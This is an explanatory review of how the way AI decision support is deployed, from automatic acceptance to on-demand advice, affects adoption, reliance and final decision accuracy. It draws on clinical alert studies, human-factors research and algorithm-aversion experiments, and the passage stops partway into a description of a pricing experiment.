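# How the way AI decision support is deployed affects adoption and continued use

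## Ways of deploying AI advice and measures of its use

AI decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation about a case, such as a diagnosis, a price or a change to a program. The same recommendation can take effect unless someone stops it, wait for approval, interrupt the person's work or appear only on request. A *deployment pattern* is the way a recommendation reaches the user and what happens if the user does nothing. Organisations choose the pattern separately from the model. The choice may affect whether people start using a system and keep using it, and how often they follow wrong advice.

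Drug warnings illustrate the range of deployment patterns. When a doctor prescribes a medicine electronically, software can check the order against the patient's other drugs, test results and allergies. Many of these programs use written rules rather than machine learning, but a hospital that installs a learned model has to make the same decisions about how to deliver warnings.

### Five deployment patterns

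Under *automatic acceptance*, the recommendation takes effect unless a person intervenes. For example, drug software would lower an excessive dose and send the corrected prescription to the pharmacy. A doctor who disagreed would have to notice the change, cancel it and re-enter the original dose, perhaps after the pharmacy had started on the order. The online retailer Zalando has used automatic acceptance for prices.

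*Mandatory review* means that a case cannot proceed until a person has looked at it and responded. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined such a warning in 15 US primary care clinics. It appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and it contained a drug order with the box already ticked. The doctor had to accept, postpone the matter to the next visit, or pick a reason for declining. Overriding the warning therefore took a few clicks and a justification at the very start of the appointment, and one doctor wrote in the comment box, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is the record system's term for the warning). Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 warnings. They postponed another 14.6%, which required no justification.

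With *on-demand advice*, the user sees advice only after asking for it. If a doctor doesn't ask, the prescription goes out as written and any warning stays unseen. A doctor who does ask can ignore the advice by closing a window. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) evaluated software at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany, that can give advice on demand or in other ways. The software contains 19 checks. The hospital set four of them to interrupt the doctor during prescribing, set three to show their results only after a click on a "check" button, and switched off the other 12.

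In *background checking*, the user still acts first, but the system then checks every case without being asked and displays a message only when it finds a problem. AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan clinics, works this way, as does the prescription software at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed the Shanghai software through 2024. The software checked more than 2.5 million prescriptions and flagged 4.84% of them.

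In the Shanghai hospital, a flag's tier determined what the doctor had to do. A reminder required no response, and the prescription went out. A warning required the doctor to revise the prescription or type a reason for keeping it. The reason went to a pharmacist if one was online, and no answer within 30 seconds counted as approval. In the mandatory tier, the software would not issue the prescription without a revision. The hospital stopped 0.99% of flagged prescriptions in the reminder tier, 54.2% in the warning tier and 96.91% in the mandatory tier. These figures do not isolate the effect of the tier, because the hospital assigned prescriptions to tiers by rule, not at random. The mandatory tier's figure also follows almost directly from its design. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions in the year, and the 30 seconds ran out in about a fifth of those.

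In *routing by risk*, the software first sorts the cases. Routine ones go ahead with little or no human attention, while doubtful ones wait until a person acts on them. A reviewer can easily reject the advice in a waiting case, but to correct the sorting itself, the reviewer must find cases that the software never sent for review.

Utah is trying out this kind of routing for prescription renewals. For Legion, one of the companies involved, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires the AI to pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. The way doctors review the AI's decisions also changes during the pilot. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the AI must be above 98%. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy,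 with a threshold of 99%. From then on, the company checks a random sample each month. A patient might not notice the change from mandatory review to something close to automatic acceptance.

The better-known Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, has a similar plan. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every request in July, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had by then asked for a halt.

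### Consent, exception and levels of automation

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has long used a simpler distinction. Under *management by consent*, the machine cannot act until the operator explicitly approves, as when a recommendation waits for a signature. Under *management by exception*, the machine can act on its own and the operator steps in to stop or correct it, as with automatic acceptance of recommendations.

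Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace management by exception to factory management. In 1911 Frederick Taylor advised that managers should receive only condensed reports that pointed out unusually good and bad results, so that they could think about policy. Engineers applied the idea to automated systems in the 1970s. Dekker and Woods tested a version planned for air traffic control, in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. They found that this made it hard for controllers to time their interventions. Early on, a controller has too little evidence to justify taking over, but by the time the evidence is clear, the situation may be hard to rescue. A computer that flags exceptions doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to set its threshold, and the flag typically comes too early or too late.

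In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred being asked before the automation acted (management by consent), and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. However, asking for consent does not guarantee a careful answer. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each with a conflict built into an instruction from air traffic control or into the way the automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss cases in which the automation did more than they expected.

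How hard it is to override automation also depends on what the operator has to do next. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a study in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. A doctor who can dismiss a warning with one click but must then rebuild an order in several screens faces a similar difficulty.

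*Levels of automation* turn the two-way distinction into a scale. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described ten levels, from a machine that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The middle of the scale matters most for decision support:

- At level 4 the machine suggests one course of action.
- At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead.
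- At level 7 it goes ahead and informs the person afterwards.

The 30-second rule in Shanghai resembles level 6, except that what goes ahead is the doctor's order and not the machine's correction.

A single rating of automation can hide differences between parts of a task, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A background drug checker is highly automated in the first two and hardly at all in the last. These ratings still leave out who starts the exchange. On-demand advice and background checking can both be at level 4, but only on-demand advice depends on the doctor remembering to ask.

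Experimenters have concentrated on a narrow part of this range. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, reviewed 105 studies of AI-assisted decisions and sorted 131 sequences of interaction into seven patterns, some of which can occur together:

| Interaction pattern | What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The user sees the case and the AI's answer together | 67 |
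| AI-follow | The user makes a provisional decision, then sees the AI's answer | 28 |
| Request-driven | The user has to ask for an answer or an explanation | 25 |
| Secondary | The AI supplies related information, such as a risk score, but no answer | 16 |
| User-guided adjustment | The user corrects or changes what the AI works with | 9 |
| Delegation | The user or the AI hands the decision to the other | 9 |
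| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for information step by step before answering | 6 |

The taxonomy describes the order of events within a decision. It does not record what happens if the user never responds, because participants in experiments nearly always have to respond. None of the seven categories matches background checking, in which most cases produce no message. On-demand advice is rarer than the count of 25 suggests. Participants requested the AI's actual solution in 14 sequences, and they could decide without requesting it in only three of those. Laboratory studies therefore provide much more evidence about how people treat advice once they have it than about whether they would look for it.

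### Five measures of use

Studies apply the word "use" to at least five different quantities.

| Measure | What it counts | Example with drug warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People or sites that have the tool | Share of wards with the software installed |
| Exposure | Eligible cases in which the tool runs and can deliver advice | Share of prescriptions checked |
| Consultation | Eligible cases in which the user seeks out the advice | Share of prescriptions for which a doctor clicks "check" |
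| Adherence | Recommendations that users follow | Share of warnings after which the doctor changes the order |
| Sustained use | Use that continues after the introduction period and its extra support have ended | Clicks, or responses to warnings, a year later |

*Adoption*, the start of regular use, can refer to an organisation or a person. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes a hospital's decision to buy a tool from a doctor's voluntary choice to consult it consistently. It distinguishes both from reliance, the rate at which people replace their initial judgement with the AI's output.

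Usage rates from different deployment patterns are not comparable. Suppose two clinics each write 1,000 prescriptions a month and install the same checker. In the first, doctors click a "check" button for 150 prescriptions, receive 12 warnings and change nine prescriptions. In the second, the software checks all 1,000 in the background, shows 50 warnings and prompts 20 changes. The usage rate is 15% in the first clinic and 100% in the second, but the 100% reflects how the software was installed and would be the same if doctors dismissed every warning unread. For an always-on tool, only doctors' response to the advice is informative. Adherence, the share of warnings that lead to a change, can also mislead on its own. It is 75% with the button and 40% with background checking, partly because doctors who ask for a check are already in doubt, yet background checking changed more than twice as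 many prescriptions. The clinics can be compared by the number of changes per 1,000 eligible prescriptions and the share of those changes that were right.

Published averages of use often combine different measures and different ways of deploying a system. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found that only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported how often clinicians used a system when they had the chance. The pooled rate was 34.2%, but it ranged from 26.1% in studies that counted events, such as individual alerts, to 65.6% in studies that counted clinicians, where a single use during the whole trial was enough. The review also combined systems that clinicians had to open with systems that appeared by themselves and could be ignored, so the average mixes consultation with response. *Barriers and facilitators to the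 implementation and adoption*, a review protocol from 2025, cites the pooled rate as the share of systems "adopted", although it measures how often clinicians used the systems.

Even within a single system, adherence depends on which action is counted. In the kidney-disease trial, doctors moved the suggested blood test into their order basket after 28.2% of warnings but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so adherence was 28% counting orders added to the basket and about 9% counting signed orders. Neither figure measures the warning's full influence. Samal and colleagues report that doctors placed and signed orders in line with the recommendation for 49.9% of patients in the group with warnings, against 34.6% in the group without, and many of those orders must have come from outside the warning window.

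When a tool is always on, sustained use means that people keep responding to it at a similar rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports yearly figures for a warning about common painkillers in patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 60% of the warnings in 2020, between 62% and 66% in the next three years, and 60% in 2024. Acceptance varied widely between departments, from 96% in emergency medicine to 43% in rheumatology.

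### Relying too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own checking. It can occur even when the software displays nothing. In early 2024, the Shanghai system flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone, a nasal spray. Pharmacists then rewrote the rule for children aged 3 to 11, and the system flagged 3,022 prescriptions in May. A doctor who had taken the earlier lack of warnings as confirmation of the dose would have shown automation bias.

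Automation bias leads to *over-reliance*, which means following a wrong recommendation when one could have decided correctly. Olson describes pilots who often accepted risky routes from a flight-planning aid that did not account for where hazardous weather was heading. A related process is *habituation*, in which people scrutinize recommendations less after repeatedly approving them without visible trouble. For example, a reviewer who has signed a hundred sound recommendations may skim the next one.

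*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the person. For example, a shop manager goes back to their own guesses after an algorithm makes one bad sales forecast, even though those guesses are further off on average.

People also neglect automation for better reasons. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often overlook how rare the danger is. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, a checker that catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones produces about 59 warnings, fewer than one in six of them correct. The Erlangen pharmacists found a similar proportion in practice. They assessed 647 warnings, mostly ones the software had classed as severe, and judged 105 (16%) both correct and relevant to the patient.

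*Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's attention to warnings after they have seen many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% for medication warnings and describes how overriding becomes a habit, so that a doctor who has dismissed many false allergy warnings may also dismiss a true one.

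## Why deployment could change use and accuracy

A deployment pattern can affect whether a person sees the advice and what they do after seeing it. Five mechanisms could explain these effects: the effort of consulting or overriding the advice, the tendency to accept the default, the wish to keep control, learning from visible errors, and habituation. Some of these could have opposite effects under the same pattern.

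### Effort and defaults

Doctors have to stop and open an on-demand tool to get its advice, whereas automatic acceptance requires effort only when they disagree and want to undo the change. If people avoid effort, doctors should rarely consult the on-demand tool and rarely override automatic changes, even if they think equally well of the software in both cases. Low use is therefore weak evidence of distrust. Lee and See note in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines, that operators may leave a machine off even though they trust it, because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than the machine saves.

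The effort of switching can also keep people in whatever arrangement they started with. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), citing Parasuraman and Riley, write in *A Framework of Automation Use* that when switching takes a lot of effort, people tend to over-rely on automation if the task began under automatic control and to neglect it if the task began under manual control. Hotel managers face a similar effort when they change a price that software has recommended.

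People may also keep a default that takes a single click to change, because they never consider the alternative or because they assume the default is what the organisation wants. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control. Participants rarely switched within a session, even after a subsystem had failed, which suggests that people can stay with a setting even when switching is easy. However, they had chosen the starting mode themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people keep a default that somebody else has set.

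### Control and visible errors

If people want to keep control, they should be more willing to adopt a system that asks for approval than one that acts alone. Dzindolet and colleagues report indirect evidence that people do want this. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. After each judgement, they saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers.

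The students' written reasons only partly support the idea that they wanted control. Some said they trusted themselves more, and others said it was fairer to earn a reward through their own work. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred the wish for control mainly from students who kept their own answers even though the detector was about as accurate as they were and the choice would not affect their reward. Experiments that let people adjust an algorithm's forecast test the idea more directly.

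People also learn how far to trust a system from the errors they see. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Too much trust for what the system can do leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. After a fault, trust drops over time and recovers gradually. A system's worst behaviour affects trust disproportionately. First impressions do too, so people trust a system less if it starts out unreliable and improves than if it starts out reliable and gets worse.

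Deployment affects what users learn about a tool because it determines what they can observe. A doctor who gives up on an on-demand tool after one bad answer won't see that the next version is better. Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they never gain the experience that might change their minds. The loop is weaker when users can see the advice without relying on it. A doctor can compare a displayed diagnosis with their own, but an operator who has switched a pump to manual control can't see how the automatic controller would have run the pump.

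People who see every recommendation a machine makes may still never learn whether it is better than they are. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled a person who supervises a machine through repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. If a doctor decides against a biopsy, the doctor may never find out whether the machine was right to recommend one. The doctor's evidence about the machine then comes only from the cases in which they did perform one.

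### Habituation

Habituation should be strongest when people must approve many recommendations and nearly all are sound, as can happen in code review. Lee and See report that people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

Other work also takes up the reviewer's attention. In laboratory studies that Lee and See discuss, people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. In one flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved later detection of failures. A constant accuracy rate may also encourage complacency. In an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants over-relied on automation that was consistently correct either 87.5% or 56.25% of the time, but not on automation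 that alternated between the two rates.

When failures are rare and checking takes a lot of time or effort, it is sensible to check only some cases. Without knowing how much harm a missed error would do, it is therefore hard to tell whether people who check less have become habituated or are using their time well. Less checking also creates a problem for employers. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which motivating people to stay vigilant becomes harder as the AI becomes more reliable.

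### Where the predictions conflict

Mandatory review leaves the decision with the user, which should raise adoption. But every approval takes effort, which should make users less likely to follow through. They may postpone cases, dismiss them quickly or approve them unread. Hospital staff could therefore be enthusiastic at launch but use the software poorly a few months later, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

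If an AI system's recommendations take effect automatically unless users override them, overrides should be rare, because overriding takes effort and people tend to keep defaults. But people who want control may refuse to switch the system on. A high adherence rate would then be measured only among the users or sites that agreed to start using it.

Users become less willing to follow a system's advice each time they notice an error, but they also check the advice less as they get used to approving it without problems. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the system is wrong and whether users find out. More accurate software might therefore lead users to rely on its advice too much instead of ignoring it.

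Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own may also affect how much they rely on it. In a version of the soldier experiment in which students saw the detector's answer first, they erred in 27% of cases when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right, so over-reliance was the larger problem. When students judged first, most later refused to let the detector determine their reward. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the first study measured errors on individual photographs and the second measured a single choice at the end.

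Parasuraman and Riley distinguish the *use* of automation (people's voluntary decision to turn it on or off) from its misuse, disuse and *abuse*. Abuse occurs when an organisation automates a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine can't do, which can encourage both misuse and disuse. They also caution that use is difficult to predict because trust, workload and risk interact and people differ widely. The mechanisms indicate the likely direction of an effect but not its size.

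### Use and fit

According to *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance* (Goodhue and Thompson, 1995), a technology improves a person's performance only if the person uses it and it fits the task, so more use does not necessarily mean better work. *Task-technology fit* is the degree to which a technology helps someone carry out their tasks, and it depends on the task and the person as well as the technology. Data from more than 600 people in two companies moderately supported this model.

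*Comment on Benbasat and Barki's "Quo Vadis TAM" article* (Goodhue, 2007) describes a study of US tax agents who were given a new software package. The agents liked it and many used it extensively, but overall use was unrelated to performance. A single usage rate would have hidden differences between the tools, since agents who used the word processor and tax calculator more performed better, while those who used the database and spreadsheets more performed worse.

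Requiring people to use a tool changes how often they use it but not how well it fits their work. Staples and Seddon (2005), in *Testing the Technology-to-Performance Chain Model*, compared voluntary and mandatory settings and found that fit affected performance in both. Users' beliefs about the technology affected how much they used it only where use was voluntary.

Fit also depends on the form of the advice. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians and AI. One emergency doctor said most colleagues ignored a sepsis risk score because it didn't help them decide what to do next. Showing the score more often would not have solved this problem. Clinicians responded more favourably to systems that recommended a specific action, such as a drug dose or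 a laboratory test.

### A model of final accuracy

A simple model can combine use, the quality of the advice and people's response to it. Suppose each decision is either right or wrong, and define:

- *h*: the person's accuracy without help
- *u*: the share of cases in which the person sees the advice
- *a*: the chance that the AI is right when the person is wrong
- *b*: the chance that the AI is wrong when the person is right
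- *r*: the chance that the person follows the AI when only the AI is right
- *s*: the chance that the person follows the AI when only the person is right

Advice changes the result only when exactly one of the two is right. The person starts out wrong in a share 1 − *h* of cases. In a share *a* of those the AI is right, and the person sees and follows the advice with probability *ur*, so advice corrects *u*(1 − *h*)*ar* of all cases. By the same reasoning, it spoils *uhbs* of all cases. Therefore:

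Final accuracy = *h* + *u*[(1 − *h*)*ar* − *hbs*]

The last two quantities correspond to measures that experimenters already use. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes when a person and an AI disagree and one of them is right: the person correctly switches to the AI's answer, wrongly switches to it, correctly keeps their own answer or wrongly keeps it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two rates based on these outcomes. "Relative positive AI reliance" is the share of a person's initial errors that they correct when the AI is right, which is *r*. "Relative positive self-reliance" is the share of correct initial decisions that they keep when the AI is wrong, which is 1 − *s*.

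In this example, a person is right in 80% of cases (*h* = 0.80), and the AI has *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1. In 1,000 cases, the person gets 200 wrong, and the AI gets 140 of those right. The AI also gets 80 of the person's 800 correct cases wrong, so on its own it is right in 860 cases. The table shows four ways to deploy the AI, with invented but plausible values for the person's behaviour.

| Deployment | *u* | *r* | *s* | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Errors introduced per 1,000 | Final accuracy |
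|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 140 | 80 | 0.860 |
| Review of every case | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 84 | 24 | 0.860 |
| On-demand advice with the same quality of review | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 34 | 10 | 0.824 |
| Near-automatic approval | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 126 | 72 | 0.854 |

Automatic acceptance corrects more errors than careful review but also introduces more, so the two are equally accurate here. On-demand advice loses 60% of the benefit because the person never sees the advice in 60% of cases. Near-automatic approval is slightly worse than having no reviewer because the reviewer rejects a tenth of the advice without telling good from bad, and more of the rejected advice would have corrected an error than introduced one.

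A reviewer adds value by following good advice more often than bad advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow advice from how well they recognize when they should. A change to the display can raise both *r* and *s* without helping people tell good advice from bad. In the model, raising both by the same amount improves final accuracy only if the AI is more accurate than the person. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessment from each source, an explanation, or both. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made participants follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The experimenters had kept the AI's accuracy at 75%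 whether or not the sources agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them did not change participants' decisions.

How selective a person needs to be depends on their skill. Advice raises accuracy only if *r*/*s* is greater than *hb*/[(1 − *h*)*a*]. In the example the threshold is 0.57, so accuracy rises even if the person follows good and bad advice equally often (*r*/*s* = 1). A specialist with *h* = 0.95 and the same *a* and *b* would have to be more than 2.7 times as likely to follow good advice as bad advice. With *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3, a ratio of only 2, the specialist's accuracy would fall slightly, from 0.95 to 0.9425.

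### When a more accurate tool does less good

Suppose a hospital can replace the AI in the example with a better one, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.05. Used alone, the new tool is right in 92% of cases, compared with 86% for the older tool. If the hospital offers the new tool only on demand, and doctors consult it in 40% of cases with the same *r* and *s*, final accuracy is about 83.4%. With the older tool, final accuracy is 86% when doctors review its advice in every case. The new tool would match that only if doctors consulted it in at least 71% of cases.

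Even a perfect tool could lead to lower final accuracy than the older one. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.4, final accuracy is 0.848. Doctors might follow a perfect tool more readily, but *r* would have to rise to 0.75 to match the final accuracy with the older tool.

These calculations assume that doctors consult the tool equally often when they are right and when they are wrong, but they may be more likely to consult it when in doubt. With the original AI, if consultation were random, the 400 consulted cases would include 80 of the doctor's 200 errors. If they included 160, accuracy with on-demand advice would reach 0.86, matching full review with less than half the consultations. The case for on-demand advice depends heavily on whether people recognise their own likely errors.

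The overlap between what the AI and the person know can matter as much as accuracy. An AI with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0 is right in 86% of cases, like the original, but it mostly succeeds where the person does. The two tools perform equally well under automatic acceptance, but under review with *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3, the second yields only 83.6% accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that the value of assistance depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's and on how well the person combines the two. Depending on these factors, the best performer may be the person alone, the AI alone or the person with the AI.

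*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this idea in an online hiring game. Participants judged 25 hypothetical applicants. They knew the job each applicant wanted, the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type, and whether someone was a good hire depended on both. Recommendations designed for the cases in which participants would be uncertain led to better decisions than recommendations that simply gave the algorithm's best guess, and to better decisions than either the participants or the algorithm made alone. The game was artificial, and knowledge is rarely divided so cleanly in real workplaces, but the results confirm that the most accurate recommendations do not always produce the most accurate decisions.

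### What the model leaves out

The model includes correct decisions but not the time they take. At one minute each, reviewing 1,000 cases takes almost 17 hours, and in the example it produces no more correct decisions than automatic acceptance. Qi and Wang include effort in their own model, in which workers divide limited capacity between doing each project well and completing more projects. A more capable AI raises total output if workers judge its ability accurately. If they overrate it, they may cut their effort so much that a more capable AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still grows with the AI's capability, but more slowly.

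Treating all errors as equal can also change which pattern looks best. McLaughlin and Spiess assign separate values to the harm of rejecting a good applicant and the harm of hiring a bad one. If an error introduced by advice does twice as much harm as one that advice corrects, review in the worked example has a net benefit equivalent to correcting 36 errors per 1,000 cases. Automatic acceptance has a net harm of 20 on the same scale, although its accuracy is the same.

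Advice may help even when people don't follow it. Parsons and colleagues found that clinicians who disagreed with a prediction often ordered another test or consulted a colleague. In the model, these cases would count as ignored advice. The model also holds the person's unaided accuracy fixed, but people who rarely practise a task can lose skill. If *h* fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and the AI were right in 90% of the additional cases the person got wrong, accuracy under review would drop from 0.86 to about 0.84. Accuracy under automatic acceptance would stay at 0.86, and the loss of skill might go unnoticed until the software failed.

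Finally, *u*, *r* and *s* can change with experience. Doctors may stop consulting an on-demand tool after a few bad answers, which lowers *u*. Habituation raises both *r* and *s* but may barely change average accuracy. If careful review in the example turned into near-automatic approval, accuracy would fall only from 0.86 to 0.854, while the number of errors introduced by advice would triple from 24 to 72 per 1,000 cases.

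## Experiments on willingness to use AI advice

Researchers can offer the same algorithm to randomly chosen groups on different terms and compare how many people in each group choose to use it. The best-known experiments of this kind used simple statistical models rather than modern AI. Participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own, with money at stake.

### Aversion after visible errors

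*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In one, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer. They predicted how well real business students had done relative to their classmates, using eight facts from each application, such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

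The experimenters varied what participants did before the paid part. Some made 15 predictions and learned how far off they were, some saw 15 of the model's predictions and their errors, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

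People who had seen the model's errors chose it less often than people who had not, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. The same happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and the model did better for 83% of them. Even these people tended to avoid the model. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, they chose it significantly less often than participants who had not seen it perform.

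Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than human errors. Seeing the model make errors lowered participants' confidence in it in all four of these experiments, whereas seeing a person make larger errors lowered their confidence in that person in only one. Participants had also expected far too much of the model. People in one control group thought it would get about 30 of the 50 state rankings exactly right, but it got six.

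Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm can learn made them less averse to it.

The effect of seeing errors is not always large. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline experiment with 1,036 participants because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and they found the effect again. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

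### Permission to adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, noted that most participants in their earlier work chose the forecasting model when they knew nothing about its performance. They then tested whether people would use a model they knew to be imperfect if they could change its forecasts.

Participants predicted how real high school students had scored on a mathematics test. All learned in advance that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose between the model's forecasts and their own, on terms the experimenters randomly assigned. The experimenters ran the task with 288 people in a laboratory and again with 816 online.

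| Experiment | What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Change nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory | Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Laboratory | Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Online | Change nothing | 47% |
| Online | Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
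| Online | Adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Whether people could adjust the forecasts mattered much more than how far they could adjust them. Those allowed to adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5 on average, and those limited to 2 moved them by only 1.3.

Another group in the laboratory saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. Their answers stayed much closer to the model's than those of people who forecast alone, probably because they saw its number before forming their own opinion. To reduce over-reliance, researchers have tested prompts that force users to think first, which are meant to prevent this kind of anchoring.

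Another experiment tested whether people would keep using the model after getting feedback. The experimenters assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, participants learned their average error and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way. Most wanted to adjust its forecasts, and 10% to 32% chose to use them unchanged.

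Of the people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of the others. This could mean that having control builds trust, but the people without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no chance to discover how poorly they forecast.

Limiting how much people could adjust the model's estimates improved accuracy. In the second round, people who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, similar to the 18.2 of those who used the estimates unchanged. The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment.

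Combining these errors with the uptake rates from the laboratory gives an estimate of how much average error falls when people are allowed to make adjustments. If 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on their own judgment, the average error is about 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the model with limited adjustments, it drops to about 19.5. Nearly all of the improvement comes from more people using the model. The estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and the participants had chosen their own methods.

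People want to adjust forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the forecasts of an earlier participant instead of the model's. Permission to adjust raised the share who accepted the human's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted the model's from 46% to 69%. People may dislike committing in advance to any source they expect to be wrong sometimes.

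### Delegation and override in a pricing game

In a forecasting task, one person's choice does not affect anyone else's result. Pricing is different, because a firm's profit also depends on what its rival charges. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied adoption in this setting with 300 participants, 100 in each of three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, participants set all prices themselves.
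- Under full delegation, they could hand over all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, with no way to intervene until the game ended.
- In the recommendation condition, they could choose at the start of each game to have the algorithm suggest a price every round, and they could override any suggestion.

Each participant ran a firm with one rival. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty computerised customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were the same, and none would pay more than 4. Production cost nothing, so two firms that both charged 4 earned 120 each. If one charged 3 instead, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Participants played five games and changed rivals between games.

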